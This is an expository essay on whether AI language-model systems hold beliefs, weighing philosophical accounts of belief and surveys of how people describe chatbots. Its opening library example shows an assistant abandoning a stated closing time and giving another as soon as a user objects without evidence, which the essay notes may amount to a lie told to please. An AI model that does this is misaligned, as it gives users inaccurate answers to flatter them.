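# Belief in artificial systems: revising the concept or preserving the ordinary notion

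## The choice and the words needed to state it

Belief is the attitude of taking something to be true. People appeal to beliefs whenever they explain one another's actions. In an example from Mandelbaum and Ballarini's *Belief* (2025), Sydney walks to the fridge because she wants a beer and thinks there is one inside. Most beliefs are more mundane and rarely come to mind, such as the belief that one has a head. Philosophers have long argued about what besides adult humans has beliefs, using test cases such as infants, animals, thermostats and chess computers. In most of the older literature, Mandelbaum and Ballarini report, machines had beliefs only on very permissive views of belief, or only in a borrowed sense. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have made that consensus harder to defend because they answer questions in sentences, give reasons,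 and increasingly act on what they have said.

Anyone who says that an artificial system believes something uses "belief" in either its everyday sense or a changed one, and it is often hard to tell which.

### The library example

Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to plan an afternoon of errands that includes returning some library books. The assistant says the library closes at six. It puts the library first, at a quarter past five, moves the supermarket to the evening, and sets a reminder to leave at five. The user replies that six sounds wrong, without giving another time or any evidence. The assistant apologises and says the library closes at eight.

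Did it believe, before the objection, that the library closes at six? ("Says", "plans" and "apologises" describe only what the system put out, as when someone remarks that a phone says it is raining.)

Other descriptions depend on the answer. If the assistant did believe it, then saying "eight" was either a change of mind or, if it kept the belief, close to a lie told to please the user. If it never believed anything about the library, it neither changed its mind nor lied, and its first answer was wrong only in the way a misprinted timetable is wrong.

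Suppose two people, Ines and Viktor, read the conversation. They agree on everything the assistant said and everything it would say in other conversations, including how often it would say "six" in a new chat, which follow-up questions it would answer consistently, and how little pushing it would take to get "eight". But Ines says it believed that the library closes at six, and Viktor says it did not. Ines may accept interpretationism, a view that *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) sets out, on which to have a belief is to behave in ways that the belief would explain well. Viktor may think that belief requires something behind the behaviour, such as conscious experience or the right sort of inner state.

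Part of this disagreement may still be about facts. A complete record of the computation may settle that part if Viktor was only waiting to see whether the assistant had a certain inner state, but it may not if he was waiting to learn whether the assistant is conscious. In *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel expects researchers to keep disagreeing about machine consciousness for a long time. Even if Ines and Viktor agreed about consciousness, they might still disagree about what counts as believing, and no further fact about the assistant would resolve that.

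The AI researcher Murray Shanahan (2022), in *Talking About Large Language Models*, built a similar case around the word "know". Alice asks her friend Bob which country lies south of Rwanda, then asks BOT, a question-answering program built on a language model. Both answer Burundi. Alice might fairly say that both knew the answer, and Shanahan asks whether she would be using "know" in one sense or two. When he asks whether something "really" knows, he is asking whether we would still want to use the word after learning more about that thing.

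*Are language models rational?* (2024) lays out a short argument that language models have beliefs: they seem to know that Paris is the capital of France, and knowledge is a kind of belief. The paper calls this argument too simple to persuade, since the open question is whether the model's internal states are beliefs at all. Anyone who doubts that the assistant believes will doubt that it knows, for the same reasons. The argument also doesn't apply to the library case. If the library closes at eight, nobody knew that it closes at six, and the question was whether the assistant believed it.

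### What the assistant is made of

At the centre of the assistant is a language model. Strictly speaking, as Shanahan (2024), in *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, explains, this is a function. Its input is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next:

P(next token | all the tokens so far)

Given "The library closes at", the model might assign a probability of 0.5 to "six", 0.3 to "eight" and the rest to other continuations (the numbers are invented). A surrounding program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. Repeating this produces a sentence. The 0.5 is initially a probability about a word, and part of the dispute is whether it ever amounts to confidence about when the library closes.

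The model gets its probabilities from two rounds of training. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes both for the systems of Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the continuation of documents such as books, news articles, computer code and forum threads. In post-training, developers feed it dialogues between a user and a character named the Assistant, and adjust the model so that helpful, accurate replies from that character become more likely and harmful or inaccurate ones less likely.

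Physically, the function is a neural network, a large arrangement of simple processing units called neurons. The units sit in layers, and each connection between them has a strength, or weight. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that training adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. In ordinary use the weights then stay fixed, but the network's internal activations, the numbers its units compute as they process a text, vary from one text to the next. Deeper layers combine simple features into more abstract ones. In a network that processes images, for example, early layers may detect edges and later ones faces.

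Activations are the obvious place to look for whatever might lie behind the assistant's "six". Computer scientists already try to infer a model's beliefs from its activations and behaviour. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, observe that the field has been doing so without a rigorous account of what would make something in a model a representation of belief. A researcher can find a pattern of activity that tracks whether a sentence is true and still not know whether to call it a belief.

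The bare model does nothing until some program runs it. Shanahan describes a series of richer systems built around it. A chatbot adds one loop that keeps drawing tokens until a reply is complete and another that alternates between the user's messages and the system's. Further additions let the system take in images, fetch web pages, run code or steer a robot. With enough of them, the system becomes an agent, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines as a system that can act in the world with limited human oversight. The library assistant is a simple agent that can set reminders and perhaps look up opening hours.

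In this design, the information about closing time can be stored in several places. It may be in the weights, learned from a page in the training data, or it may be on a web page the assistant has just fetched or in a note it saved last week. Once the assistant has written "six", the information is also in the transcript, which the program feeds back to the model to generate each new token. So the plan might fit a six o'clock closing because the model has a stable record of the library's hours, or only because the word "six" appears a few lines earlier. A person who plans a trip around six o'clock may also be relying on a note, but with people we seldom have to ask whether there was anything besides the note.

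The word "it" in "Did it believe?" also needs a careful definition. Marks and colleagues separate the language model from the Assistant, which they regard as something like a character in a story that the model writes. They are wary of ascribing beliefs to the model but readily discuss the character's beliefs. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, proposes that users talk to a virtual entity tied to the memory of one conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Shanahan finds talk of beliefs in the bare model misleading because the model is entirely passive. In the library question, "it" means the running system that the user deals with, which is the model together with the program around it. A claim about the bare model needs separate evidence.

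### Word, concept and theory

Fever is a useful comparison. The English word "fever" and its German equivalent express the same concept, roughly that of being ill and too hot. People used this concept to sort the sick from the well long before anyone could explain what happens in a feverish body. Physiologists later developed the theory that, in a fever, the brain raises the temperature that the body maintains. The theory gave doctors a reason to adjust the concept. They no longer count heatstroke as fever, however hot the patient, and call it hyperthermia instead.

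"Belief" has the same three layers, and the word is the least reliable of them. Mandelbaum and Ballarini note that in English, Urdu and Swahili, "I believe that" often signals a faith-like conviction and at other times signals doubt. Philosophers mean neither, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) explains that a belief in their sense need not involve uncertainty or long reflection. Someone who would never say that the assistant "believes" the library closes at six might still say that it "thinks" so, and for present purposes the two verbs mean the same thing.

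The concept of belief is whatever guides people in deciding what counts as believing. The ordinary notion of belief, also called the pretheoretic or folk notion, is the concept people use, without relying on a theory, when they say that someone thinks or believes something. A theory of belief is a claim about what the concept picks out, such as a sentence stored in the head or a pattern in how someone acts and reasons. Two people can share the concept but hold rival theories, as people once did about fever.

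Philosophers disagree about whether to focus on the word "belief", the concept or the mental state. Shanahan distrusts claims about what belief "is" and prefers to ask how people use, or should use, the word. Mandelbaum and Ballarini complain that interest in the word and the concept has drawn attention away from the mental state itself. On Shanahan's approach, Ines and Viktor need to work out when it is appropriate to talk of belief, whereas on Mandelbaum and Ballarini's, they need to find out what belief is and then check whether the assistant has any.

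### The four answers

Preservation means applying or withholding "belief" by the standards of the ordinary notion as they stand. Revision means changing those standards. Each comes in two forms:

- Keep the ordinary notion and say yes: some AI systems already meet the standards by which people count as believers.
- Keep the ordinary notion and say no: by those same standards, AI systems do not believe anything.
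- Widen the notion, so that states like the assistant's count as beliefs even if they did not before.
- Restrict "belief" to a narrower class of states, and give whatever the machines have a name of its own.

All four options have defenders, or nearly so. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) concludes that many existing accounts of belief already allow agents built on language models to have beliefs. Shanahan denies that a simple system like BOT has beliefs "properly speaking", but allows that richer systems might. Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, suggests replacing the all-or-nothing notion with one that admits degrees along several dimensions. Chalmers and Schwitzgebel each use a second term. Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs", and Schwitzgebel has coined "belief*" for a state that has the behavioural pattern of belief, with no commitment about consciousness.

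Someone's verdict on the library does not show whether they are preserving the ordinary notion of belief or revising it. Ines may say "yes, it believed that" because she thinks the assistant meets the old standards or because she has adopted new ones. Viktor, who says "no," may likewise be reporting what "belief" has always required or proposing that it should require more from now on.

Whether a theory preserves or revises the ordinary notion of belief depends on what one takes that notion to contain. Schwitzgebel and the philosopher Krzysztof Posłajko have similar theories, on which facts about belief are facts about how someone is disposed to act, think and feel, and do not depend on the underlying mechanism. Yet Machcewicz-Grad and Tarnowski (2025), introducing *Unreal Beliefs*, a journal issue on Posłajko's book, place the two on opposite sides. Schwitzgebel thinks he is spelling out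 the concept people already have. Posłajko thinks people conceive of beliefs as hidden inner causes, so he considers much the same theory a substantial revision.

### Why neither course is comfortable

The ordinary notion of belief is hard to keep for artificial systems because it developed around humans and other animals. Shanahan illustrates its original use with a scene in which someone asks whether a pot is full, and another person walks over, looks in, and changes what they say and do. Outside such scenes, we may be unable to tell whether the notion applies. If a friend had said six, planned for six and switched to eight as soon as someone frowned, we would ask whether she had looked it up, whether she was sure, and whether she was just being agreeable. For the assistant, it is unclear what would count as an answer to some of these questions. Schwitzgebel suspects that everyday thinking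 about belief contains conflicting strands, and says that people's judgements diverge where only part of the usual pattern is present. In that case, ordinary standards may not settle the library question.

The ordinary notion of belief may also settle the question too easily. If it requires a living body, feelings, or projects of one's own, then the assistant believed nothing. But until recently nearly everything that anyone seriously called a believer was an animal, and a feature that all believers happened to share can become part of a concept without serving any purpose in it. Viktor would be right about the word, but Ines could still ask why that feature should matter to whether the assistant took the library to close at six.

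New standards for belief can be as precise as we want. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) ask whether an observer can predict a model's responses to new prompts from a single hidden quantity, which they infer from the model's outputs and interpret as a degree of belief. In the library case, the observer would estimate one number from the assistant's answers about closing time, then use it to predict whether the assistant would schedule a visit at seven. They find that highly capable models are usefully described in this way. Viktor can accept the result in full and reply that he was asking about something else. Philosophers call this the charge of changing the subject, and it can be made against any revision of the concept, including one that supports his conclusion.

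Choosing a more modest word does not solve the problem either. In *A decision theorist walks into a seminar* (2026), a sketch signed "Jessica" on a statistics blog, a speaker mentions the "beliefs" of language models, and the audience objects. The speaker tries "subjective distributions", "belief-like representation", "pseudo-probability vectors" and finally "states", and the audience raises a new objection each time. Jessica wrote below the sketch that the real speaker had faced "a genuine bind", because the study drew on decision theory, where "belief distribution" is the conventional name for the probabilities an agent reports.

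Posłajko, in *Defending Minimal Non-Realism*, separates the question of whether we can extend talk of belief to robots from the question of whether we should. He thinks that beliefs have no hidden essence, which leaves room to shape the concept to our practical and moral needs, so the second question is a real one for him. If belief does have a hidden nature, as fever did, then what we need from the word cannot decide whether the assistant believed that the library closes at six.

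## What the ordinary notion of belief includes

Seven features are the usual candidates for what the ordinary notion of belief includes. A belief may have to aim at truth, guide action, support inferences, respond to evidence, be somewhere inside the believer, cause behaviour, or feel like something to the person who has it. When Sydney goes to the fridge because she thinks there is beer in it, her belief plausibly has all seven, so we can't learn from her case which ones people require. We can learn more from cases where some are missing.

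### What people go by

Aiming at truth separates belief from imagining and guessing. Someone who merely imagines that the fridge is full doesn't take it to be full. *Belief through Thick and Thin* (Buckwalter, Rose and Turri, 2015) tested guessing with a story about Sloan, who never attends his astronomy class and picks the right answer to an exam question at random. Only 23% of participants said that Sloan believed his answer.

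A belief also commits a person to other claims. Zawidzki, in *Locating Belief on the Spectrum of Existence*, gives the example of believing that Cleveland is north of Columbus, which commits a person to Columbus being south of Cleveland. If someone affirmed the first and denied the second, we would wonder whether they understood what they were saying.

The link between belief and action is looser. Posłajko borrows the philosopher Crispin Wright's example of a person who believes that the sea is cold and may refuse to swim or plunge in, depending on what they like. We can also keep attributing a belief to someone whose actions conflict with it. Zawidzki observes that if a friend says a team will lose and then bets on it to win, we can ask for an explanation and still say that our friend thinks the team will lose.

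Experiments have tested how far a person's words, evidence and conduct can diverge before others stop saying that the person believes something. They began as a challenge to the textbook claim that anyone who knows something also believes it. In *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011) presented five stories to passers-by on an American campus. Each person read one story and answered one yes-or-no question. Thirty people judged whether the character knew a particular statement to be true, and another thirty judged whether the character believed it.

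| Character | Statement | Knows | Believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kate panics in an exam and writes, as a guess, a date she has revised many times | Queen Elizabeth died in 1603 | 87% | 37% |
| Ben drives towards a bridge out of habit, the day after reading about its closure | The bridge is closed | 67% | 50% |
| Juliet, a professor, treats student athletes as less intelligent, though she has good evidence that they aren't and says so | Her athletic students are as capable as the others | 63% | 23% |
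| Jamie shouts in alarm when a friend turns on a tap, after a film in which monsters come out of taps | Only water would come out | 83% | 30% |
| Tim dismisses every sign of his wife's affair | His wife is cheating on him | 87% | 67% |

Across the five stories, 77% ascribed knowledge and 41% ascribed belief. Juliet, a character in one of them, has the evidence, accepts it and says the right thing, but most people still denied that she believed it.

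Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel explain this with the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's idea that knowing is a capacity and believing is a tendency. Juliet knows that athletes are as capable as the rest because she can use that information. But she rarely uses it, so it is unclear whether she believes that they are. If that is right, storing information is not enough for belief, and a believer must also use it with some consistency.

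With thirty people in each group, any single percentage could be off by up to 18 points either way, and the gaps in Ben's and Tim's stories could be due to chance. Consistency may also matter less than Juliet's case suggests. Answers from more than 5,000 people in 22 countries indicate that, in at least some circumstances, people attribute a belief to a character who sincerely asserts it and disregard conduct that doesn't fit.

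### Conviction

Kate's low score may have a simpler explanation. In *Knowledge entails dispositional belief*, Rose and Schaffer (2012) separate conscious endorsement from information that a person holds in mind and could endorse later. People keep the second kind of belief even while asleep. Rose and Schaffer asked about Kate again, adding that information she held but couldn't access would count as belief. About 60% then ascribed both knowledge and belief to her, according to Buckwalter and colleagues. But Rose and Schaffer had told participants what to count as belief, so the result shows only that people can use the word that way when asked.

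Murray, Sytsma and Livengood looked for a case in which nothing stops the character from recalling the information. In their case, Karen's parents taught her that the earth is at the centre of the universe, and she still holds that it doesn't revolve around the sun. In her physics exam she answers that it does, and she gets full marks. Of the participants, 46% said that Karen knows that the earth revolves around the sun but doesn't believe it. Murray and colleagues conclude that belief, unlike knowledge, requires mental assent.

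Buckwalter and colleagues suggest that people have two notions of belief. Having a thin belief only requires representing something as true and storing it as information. A thick belief also involves some emotion or commitment, such as being glad that it is true, openly affirming it, or acting to promote it. On this view, Karen has a thin belief that the earth goes around the sun but no thick one.

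They tested the idea on 329 people in three groups. In the first group, which read the original story, 11% said Karen believed that the earth revolves around the sun. In the second, which read a version where she later tells her friends that she can't deny the evidence, 61% said so. The third group read the original story and was asked instead whether Karen thinks so "at least on some level", and 66% said yes. When the same people answered both questions about the original story, 20% said she believed it and 52% said she thought so at least on some level.

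The figures show that "believe" is more demanding than "think on some level", but they are weaker evidence that there are two separate concepts. In the original story, Karen holds that the earth does not go around the sun, so the remark to her friends may change her mind rather than add feeling to a belief she already had. The last group's question also changes the verb and adds "at least on some level", which encourages anyone in doubt to answer yes.

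Belief does not require a particular feeling. Hume thought that belief differs from imagination in how it feels, and Murray and colleagues mention a feeling of conviction as one form that assent could take. But a person can affirm something or act on it without any particular feeling, and people still have beliefs while they are asleep.

### Three accounts of the same practice

Philosophers have built three main accounts of belief from this everyday practice. They agree about the cases of Sydney and the beer but disagree about which features make up the belief and which are only signs of it.

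Representationalism is the view that a belief is an inner state that has a content and plays a certain causal role. A state in Sydney's head has the content that there is beer in the fridge, and together with her desire for a beer, it causes her to go to the kitchen. On this view, being stored inside and causing behaviour are central to belief, and what Sydney says and does is evidence of what she has stored. A representationalist would ask which representations of her students Juliet has and which of them affect her teaching, since she might have two that conflict.

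On a dispositional account, to believe something is to be disposed to act and reason in characteristic ways, and on Schwitzgebel's version also to have certain conscious experiences. Bantegnie, in *Dispositionalism and Realism*, describes belief as a bundle of dispositions, each of which an if-then sentence can express. For example, if Sydney believes there is beer, she would say yes if someone asked her, and she would look elsewhere if she found the fridge empty. Similarly, when we call sugar soluble, we are saying what it would do in water, and we can predict that without knowing its chemistry. Juliet has some of the dispositions that go with believing in her students' abilities and lacks others. A dispositional account can say that she is between believing and not believing, and that no hidden fact about her would settle the matter.

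Interpretationism, whose best-known defender is the philosopher Daniel Dennett, starts from the person who ascribes the belief. Zawidzki explains that someone playing chess against a computer expects it to make the most rational move, given where the pieces are and the aim of checkmate, without trying to work out its computations. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs, namely those that make the best rational sense of what it does. Inference and evidence matter most on this view, because the method assumes that the believer is largely rational. Dennett accepts the awkward consequence that two quite different sets of beliefs might fit a person's behaviour equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them.

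The last two accounts are closely related, since neither depends on the mechanism. The philosopher Devin Curry even argues that dispositional accounts need interpretationism, because what someone believes depends on the models that interpreters use to make sense of that person.

### Criteria, commitments and "because"

Posłajko thinks that everyday practice supports both sides, because the concept of belief has two parts. Its application criteria are the superficial evidence people use to ascribe beliefs, such as what someone says and does. Its metaphysical commitments are what people then assume about the state they have ascribed. For example, after hearing Sydney talk and watching her walk to the kitchen, we say that she believes there is beer in the fridge. We are then inclined to infer that something had been stored inside her until the right occasion and made her go.

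He thinks ordinary speakers go wrong in making this inference. He doubts that people who share a belief have anything else in common that would explain what they do. He expects believers to be more like valves, which have little in common except being valves, than like predators, which share many features besides hunting other animals. Still, it can be true that Sydney believes there is beer in the fridge even if we have the wrong picture of what her believing consists in. He therefore wants to keep ascribing beliefs and correct the picture.

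Posłajko's main evidence that people have that picture is their use of the word "because", an argument he takes from the philosopher Frances Egan. People say "She quit smoking because she believed it was affecting her health." They also say that a fire started because the wiring was overloaded, where "because" plainly introduces a cause. Unless something shows that the word works differently when the subject is the mind, we should assume that people take beliefs to be causes as well.

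Several contributors to *Unreal Beliefs* dispute this. Bantegnie points out that "because" often introduces something other than a cause. For example, seven is prime because only 1 and 7 divide it, and a room gets colder because the kinetic energy of its air molecules has dropped. Posłajko answers that such explanations are broadly a priori, meaning we can know the connection without observing it, whereas the link between a person's reasons and actions is contingent. His answer fits the prime number better than the cold room, since physicists had to discover how temperature is related to molecules.

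Zawidzki adds that people often cite beliefs to justify an action after the fact. He accepts that talk of belief is partly causal and objects only to treating it as entirely causal. Posłajko concedes that the non-causal reading is possible but considers his own reading simpler, since it gives "because" the same meaning everywhere.

Kalis says in *The Folk Are Doing Fine (But the Philosophers Are in Trouble)* that people use "because" and even "cause" in a practical way, without any theory of causation behind it. She suspects that the idea of beliefs as inner causes comes mostly from philosophers and psychologists, and that other people picked it up from them. Posłajko, who admits he is speculating, suggests instead that Westerners already thought of minds as hidden inner realms and that their philosophy and psychology grew out of this view.

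Komorowska-Mach, in *Rethinking Folk Realism About Beliefs*, makes the most damaging reply, because she accepts that people think of the mind as an inner cause. When people say that branches break because it is windy, they don't imagine an object called windiness striking the tree. "Windy" stands for whatever in the weather is responsible, and in her view "belief" works the same way. She argues that we grasp another person's outlook as a whole, often without words, and have to divide it into clauses to tell someone else about it. People talk about what a friend believes, but they never ask exactly how many beliefs the friend has on a subject, as they might if they thought of beliefs as separate items.

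Posłajko accepts most of this description but maintains that people regard beliefs as standing states, stored in the mind until something activates them, and reason accordingly. He calls his claim about ordinary speakers perhaps the riskiest part of his book and says that evidence could refute it. At present there is a fairly good case that ordinary speakers are committed to inner causes of some kind, but only a weak case that they are committed to a separate cause for each belief.

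### Separate causes and neural networks

A well-known argument about neural networks depends on that difference. William Ramsey, Stephen Stich and Joseph Garon published it in 1990, and Stich, in *Do True Believers Exist?*, later restated it. It has two premises:

1. Common sense treats beliefs as discrete states that have a content and play a causal role in producing other beliefs and behaviour. So it generally makes sense to ask whether a particular belief played a part in a particular inference, and the question generally has a definite answer.
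2. In certain neural networks no such answer exists. These networks spread each piece of information over many connections, and each connection helps to store many pieces at once. Nobody can say which of the stored pieces produced a given output.

An example about Inspector Clouseau illustrates the first premise. A butler says that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Clouseau has long believed that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train no longer runs, so he infers that the butler is lying. On the common-sense view, either belief alone could have led him to this conclusion, or both together could have, and one of these is what actually happened.

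If both premises hold, a machine with a memory of that kind has no beliefs as common sense understands them, however sensibly it answers. Suppose the library assistant ran on such a network, and the network had learned two things: that the library closes at six, and that the library keeps the same hours as the museum, which closes at six. Then there would be no fact about which of these led it to say "six".

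Ramsey, Stich and Garon made this argument about people. They claimed that if such networks are good models of human memory, nobody has beliefs in the common-sense sense. So anyone who uses the argument to deny beliefs to machines needs a reason to think that brains store information differently. Otherwise, the argument implies that Sydney has no belief about the beer either. Whether a given language model stores information in the way the second premise describes is an empirical question, and knowing that the model is a neural network is not enough to answer it.

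Both premises have opponents. Dispositionalists and interpretationists reject the first because, on their views, if a creature behaves in the right ways, no discovery about the mechanism could show that it has no beliefs. Komorowska-Mach's point about the wind also counts against the first premise.

The philosopher Andy Clark attacked the second premise. He proposed that we can find out which belief caused an action by asking what would have happened without it. I wouldn't have phoned for help if I hadn't believed that there had been a car crash, but I would have phoned even if I hadn't believed that cats have fur. The test needs no separate state for each belief, so it could work even in a network that mixes everything together. Stich replied with the example of Clouseau. Suppose that only the belief about the train led Clouseau to his conclusion. Without it, he might have remembered that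 the hotel was closed and reached the same conclusion. Clark's test would then wrongly imply that the belief about the train played no part. People often have several beliefs that would each lead them to the same conclusion, so this problem is common.

Stich himself came to doubt what the argument could establish. Even if common sense is wrong about how beliefs work, it doesn't follow that there are no beliefs, any more than mistakes about whales would show that there are no whales. Whether "belief" still refers to anything depends on how wrong we can be about something and still refer to it. If a few mistakes were enough to prevent reference, hardly anything we talk about would exist. If no amount of error were enough, we could say that phlogiston, the substance chemists once thought burning things gave off, was real all along and was simply oxygen. Stich concludes that in cases like belief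 there is probably no fact of the matter. That leaves room for a choice like Posłajko's, to keep applying the word by the familiar criteria but give up the assumption about separate inner causes. This would revise the concept but leave most everyday ascriptions of belief unchanged.

### One notion or several

English speakers don't use "think" and "believe" interchangeably, although the discussion so far has mostly treated them as two words for one attitude. Heiphetz, Landers and Van Leeuwen, in *Does "Think" Mean the Same Thing as "Believe"?*, examined large collections of English text and ran three experiments. They found that people typically used "believe" more with religious statements and "think" more with factual ones. Neither how widely people agreed about a statement nor how far participants knew it to be true seemed to explain the pattern. Van Leeuwen (2019), in *The Meanings of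 "Think" and "Believe"*, adds that both verbs have other uses, such as hedging. Van Leeuwen, Weisman and Luhrmann (2021), in *To Believe Is Not to Think*, found a similar division in the United States, Ghana, Thailand, China and Vanuatu.

Van Leeuwen takes this as a sign of two attitudes. Factual belief gives way to evidence, while what he calls religious credence is tied to identity and gives way much less easily. Religious credence need not be about religion. Van Leeuwen (2026), in *The wide angle*, uses the example of climate change, where a claim that evidence ought to settle can become a sign of group membership. *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes* (2024) replies that in many cases, though far from all, what people believe explains their unusual behaviour without the need for a separate attitude. Word choice can't settle that dispute, but it suggests that responding to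 evidence is more central to what people call thinking than to much of what they call believing.

"Think" and "believe" don't divide the cases consistently, either. When Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel used "think" in their question, 39% overall said yes about Ben, Juliet and Jamie, close to the 34% for "believe". For Kate, the figure rose from 37% to 77%. They suspect that some people took "think" to mean "guess" in her case. But people don't always count a guess as thinking, since only 28% of those asked said that Sloan thought his random answer was right, even "on some level".

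Words for belief in other languages have different implications. Kalis reports a comparison in which the English "believe that" implies some readiness to give arguments and to yield to better ones, while the nearest Russian verb, *sčitat'*, implies instead that the speaker took time to form the opinion. In some communities in the Moroccan High Atlas, people generally explain what someone does by pointing to other behaviour or to appearance ("he is unshaven") and seldom mention what the person believes. They manage well this way, and on Kalis's account they still have a notion of an inner life.

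Zawidzki concludes that the folk concept of belief is incoherent and that any systematic theory therefore has to discard part of it. He says people treat beliefs as definite inner causes but resist the idea that a belief could be a computational state. Representationalists usually keep the idea of inner causes and drop the resistance to computational states, so they are revisionists too.

A word with several senses is easier to preserve than an incoherent concept, because speakers only have to say which sense they mean. When Ines says that the assistant believed the library closes at six, she may mean that it represented six as the closing time. When Viktor denies this, he may mean that it had no conviction about the matter. If ordinary usage includes both her thin sense and his thick one, they could both be right, and neither would have changed the meaning of the word.

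## How people already use belief words about machines

In *Computing machinery and intelligence*, the mathematician Alan Turing (1950) predicted that by the end of the century people would be able to talk of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". He expected both the use of words and educated opinion to change, but didn't say how much of each change he had in mind. People might form a higher opinion of machines while meaning the same thing by "think", or they might start using the word more loosely.

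Turing refused to settle whether machines can think by looking at how people talked in his own day. If common usage fixed the meaning of "machine" and "think", we could answer the question with a Gallup poll, which he called absurd. He asked instead whether a machine could pass for a human in a typed conversation. He admitted that he couldn't drop the original question altogether, because people would disagree about whether the new one was a fair substitute.

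By the end of the twentieth century, people were talking about machines as Turing had predicted, but others still contradicted them. In 2003 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote in an encyclopaedia article that computer-controlled automata could think and remember by the late twentieth century. The philosophers McLaughlin and Rose (2018) replied in *On the Matter of Robot Minds* that there were no thinking machines, and that anyone who used "thinking" in a special AI sense should say so.

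The ordinary notion of belief is the one ordinary speakers use, so what they are willing to say about machines is some evidence of what the notion covers, though a poll can't show whether machines believe anything.

### Robots that believe but do not feel

Before chatbots were common, philosophers tested people's judgements with imaginary robots. In an experiment that McLaughlin and Rose cite alongside their own, the philosopher Bryce Huebner described a character to 95 people. Depending on the version, the character was a human or a robot, with either a human brain or a computer processor. Participants said how far they agreed that he felt pain and that he believed that 2+2=4.

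Most people agreed that the character had the belief in every version, and Huebner found no statistically reliable difference between the four. People were much more likely to agree that the ordinary human felt pain than that the other three did. Only 11 of 25 people agreed that the human with a processor felt pain, and only 9 of 23 agreed about the robot with a human brain. A second experiment, which had 109 participants and replaced pain with an emotion, gave a similar result. Huebner concluded that common sense is functionalist about belief, meaning that what a thing is made of doesn't matter as long as its parts work together in the right way.

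With about 25 people per version, the experiments could easily have missed a moderate difference in how readily people ascribed belief. The example also favours the robot, since people expect computers to get arithmetic right more than anything else. Huebner himself acknowledged that people might care about biology in other contexts.

McLaughlin and Rose tested feeling more thoroughly. They described robots made of silicon and steel that no observer could distinguish from a newborn baby, a koala, a praying mantis or a Venus flytrap. They asked 81 people whether each robot and its living counterpart would feel pain, an itch, warmth and pressure. People mostly said that the living things would have these sensations and the robots would not. More people attributed such feelings to the real Venus flytrap than to the robot baby. In a second study of 170 people, those who scored higher on a test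 of reflective thinking were even less willing to attribute feelings to the robots.

They suggest that judgements about belief and judgements about feeling may work differently, although they did not ask about belief. Learning that a robot is made of unfamiliar material might stop people from saying that it is in pain but not from saying what it believes or wants. If that is right, anyone who denies that machines have beliefs because machines feel nothing is adding a condition that many ordinary speakers don't apply.

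### What people say about chatbots

Surveys about real systems show the same gap between thinking and feeling, but belief turns up on the other side of it.

Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, asked 410 American adults in the summer of 2024 to rate how capable ChatGPT was of twenty mental states. The list included knowing, reasoning and planning, but not believing. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, did ask about belief. In November 2024, they had 470 American adults without special knowledge of AI rate language models on forty capacities, and in August 2025 they asked another 604 people about ten of those capacities.

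| Survey | Scale | Higher-rated group | Lower-rated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colombatto and colleagues, summer 2024 | 1 to 100 | 59 (ten states, including knowing, reasoning and memory) | 12 (ten states, including happiness, fear and guilt) |
| Chen and colleagues, November 2024 | 1 to 7 | 5.6 (knowing things, remembering things, reasoning, doing computations, having intelligence) | 2.1 (holding beliefs, having thoughts, having intentions, having free will, being self-aware) |
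| Chen and colleagues, August 2025 | 1 to 7 | 5.2 (the same five) | 2.2 (the same five) |

Chen and colleagues derived these groups from people's ratings using factor analysis, which puts two capacities together when people who rate one highly also tend to rate the other highly. "Knowing things" was grouped with doing computations, while "holding beliefs" was grouped with free will and self-awareness, in a group they informally call emotional. The averages are for whole groups, so they don't give the exact score for belief, but they suggest that people readily say a chatbot knows things and are reluctant to say it holds beliefs.

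This makes no sense on the textbook view that whoever knows something also believes it, but people also ascribe knowledge more readily than belief to some human characters, such as the student who panics in an exam. The wording may matter too. "Holding beliefs" suggests having convictions, such as religious or political ones, which is close to the thick sense of belief, but believing that 2+2=4 takes no conviction. Huebner also asked about one particular belief, whereas Chen and colleagues asked about a general capacity. Neither survey asked whether a chatbot that gives a closing time thinks that the library closes then, the question that would help most with the library case.

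People are more divided about consciousness. When Colombatto and colleagues asked people how far ChatGPT had conscious experiences, 43% chose the lowest point on the scale and the rest allowed at least some possibility. The median rating was still only 6 out of 100. *AI models as consciousness attributors* describes an earlier survey in which a chatbot's remarks about itself and expressions of emotion did more to make it seem conscious than its apparent knowledge did. The same feature made some people more inclined to see consciousness and others less.

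### Mental words in print

Counts of how often writers describe AI in human terms vary widely. In *Exploring Supervised Approaches to the Detection of Anthropomorphic Language in the Reporting*, Shardlow, Williams and colleagues found some human-like description of AI in 74% of a year's abstracts from ACL, a leading conference on language technology, and in 88% of news articles from the same period. Jo Mackiewicz and Jeanine Aune of Iowa State University were surprised to find that news writing did not typically describe AI in human terms, News from the States reports. *Generative AI, large language models, and their agentic framing in news media* reports that 45.5% of articles about language models presented the technology as an agent, and 8.8% did so in explicitly mental terms.

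These results conflict less than they appear to. An article counts towards the 88% if it contains a single human-like description, even if every other sentence about AI is plain. The researchers also define human-like descriptions differently. Mackiewicz and Aune read verbs in context and decided that "learns" does not always liken the technology to a person, since "machine learning" is the name of a technique. The 8.8% figure suggests that journalists write about what AI does far more often than about what it thinks.

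### Whether people mean it

Suppose a user of the library assistant tells a friend, "It thinks the library closes at six." She may mean this literally. She may be speaking figuratively, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. She may be playing along with a character she knows is fictional. Or the remark may be shorthand for "it gave six as the closing time".

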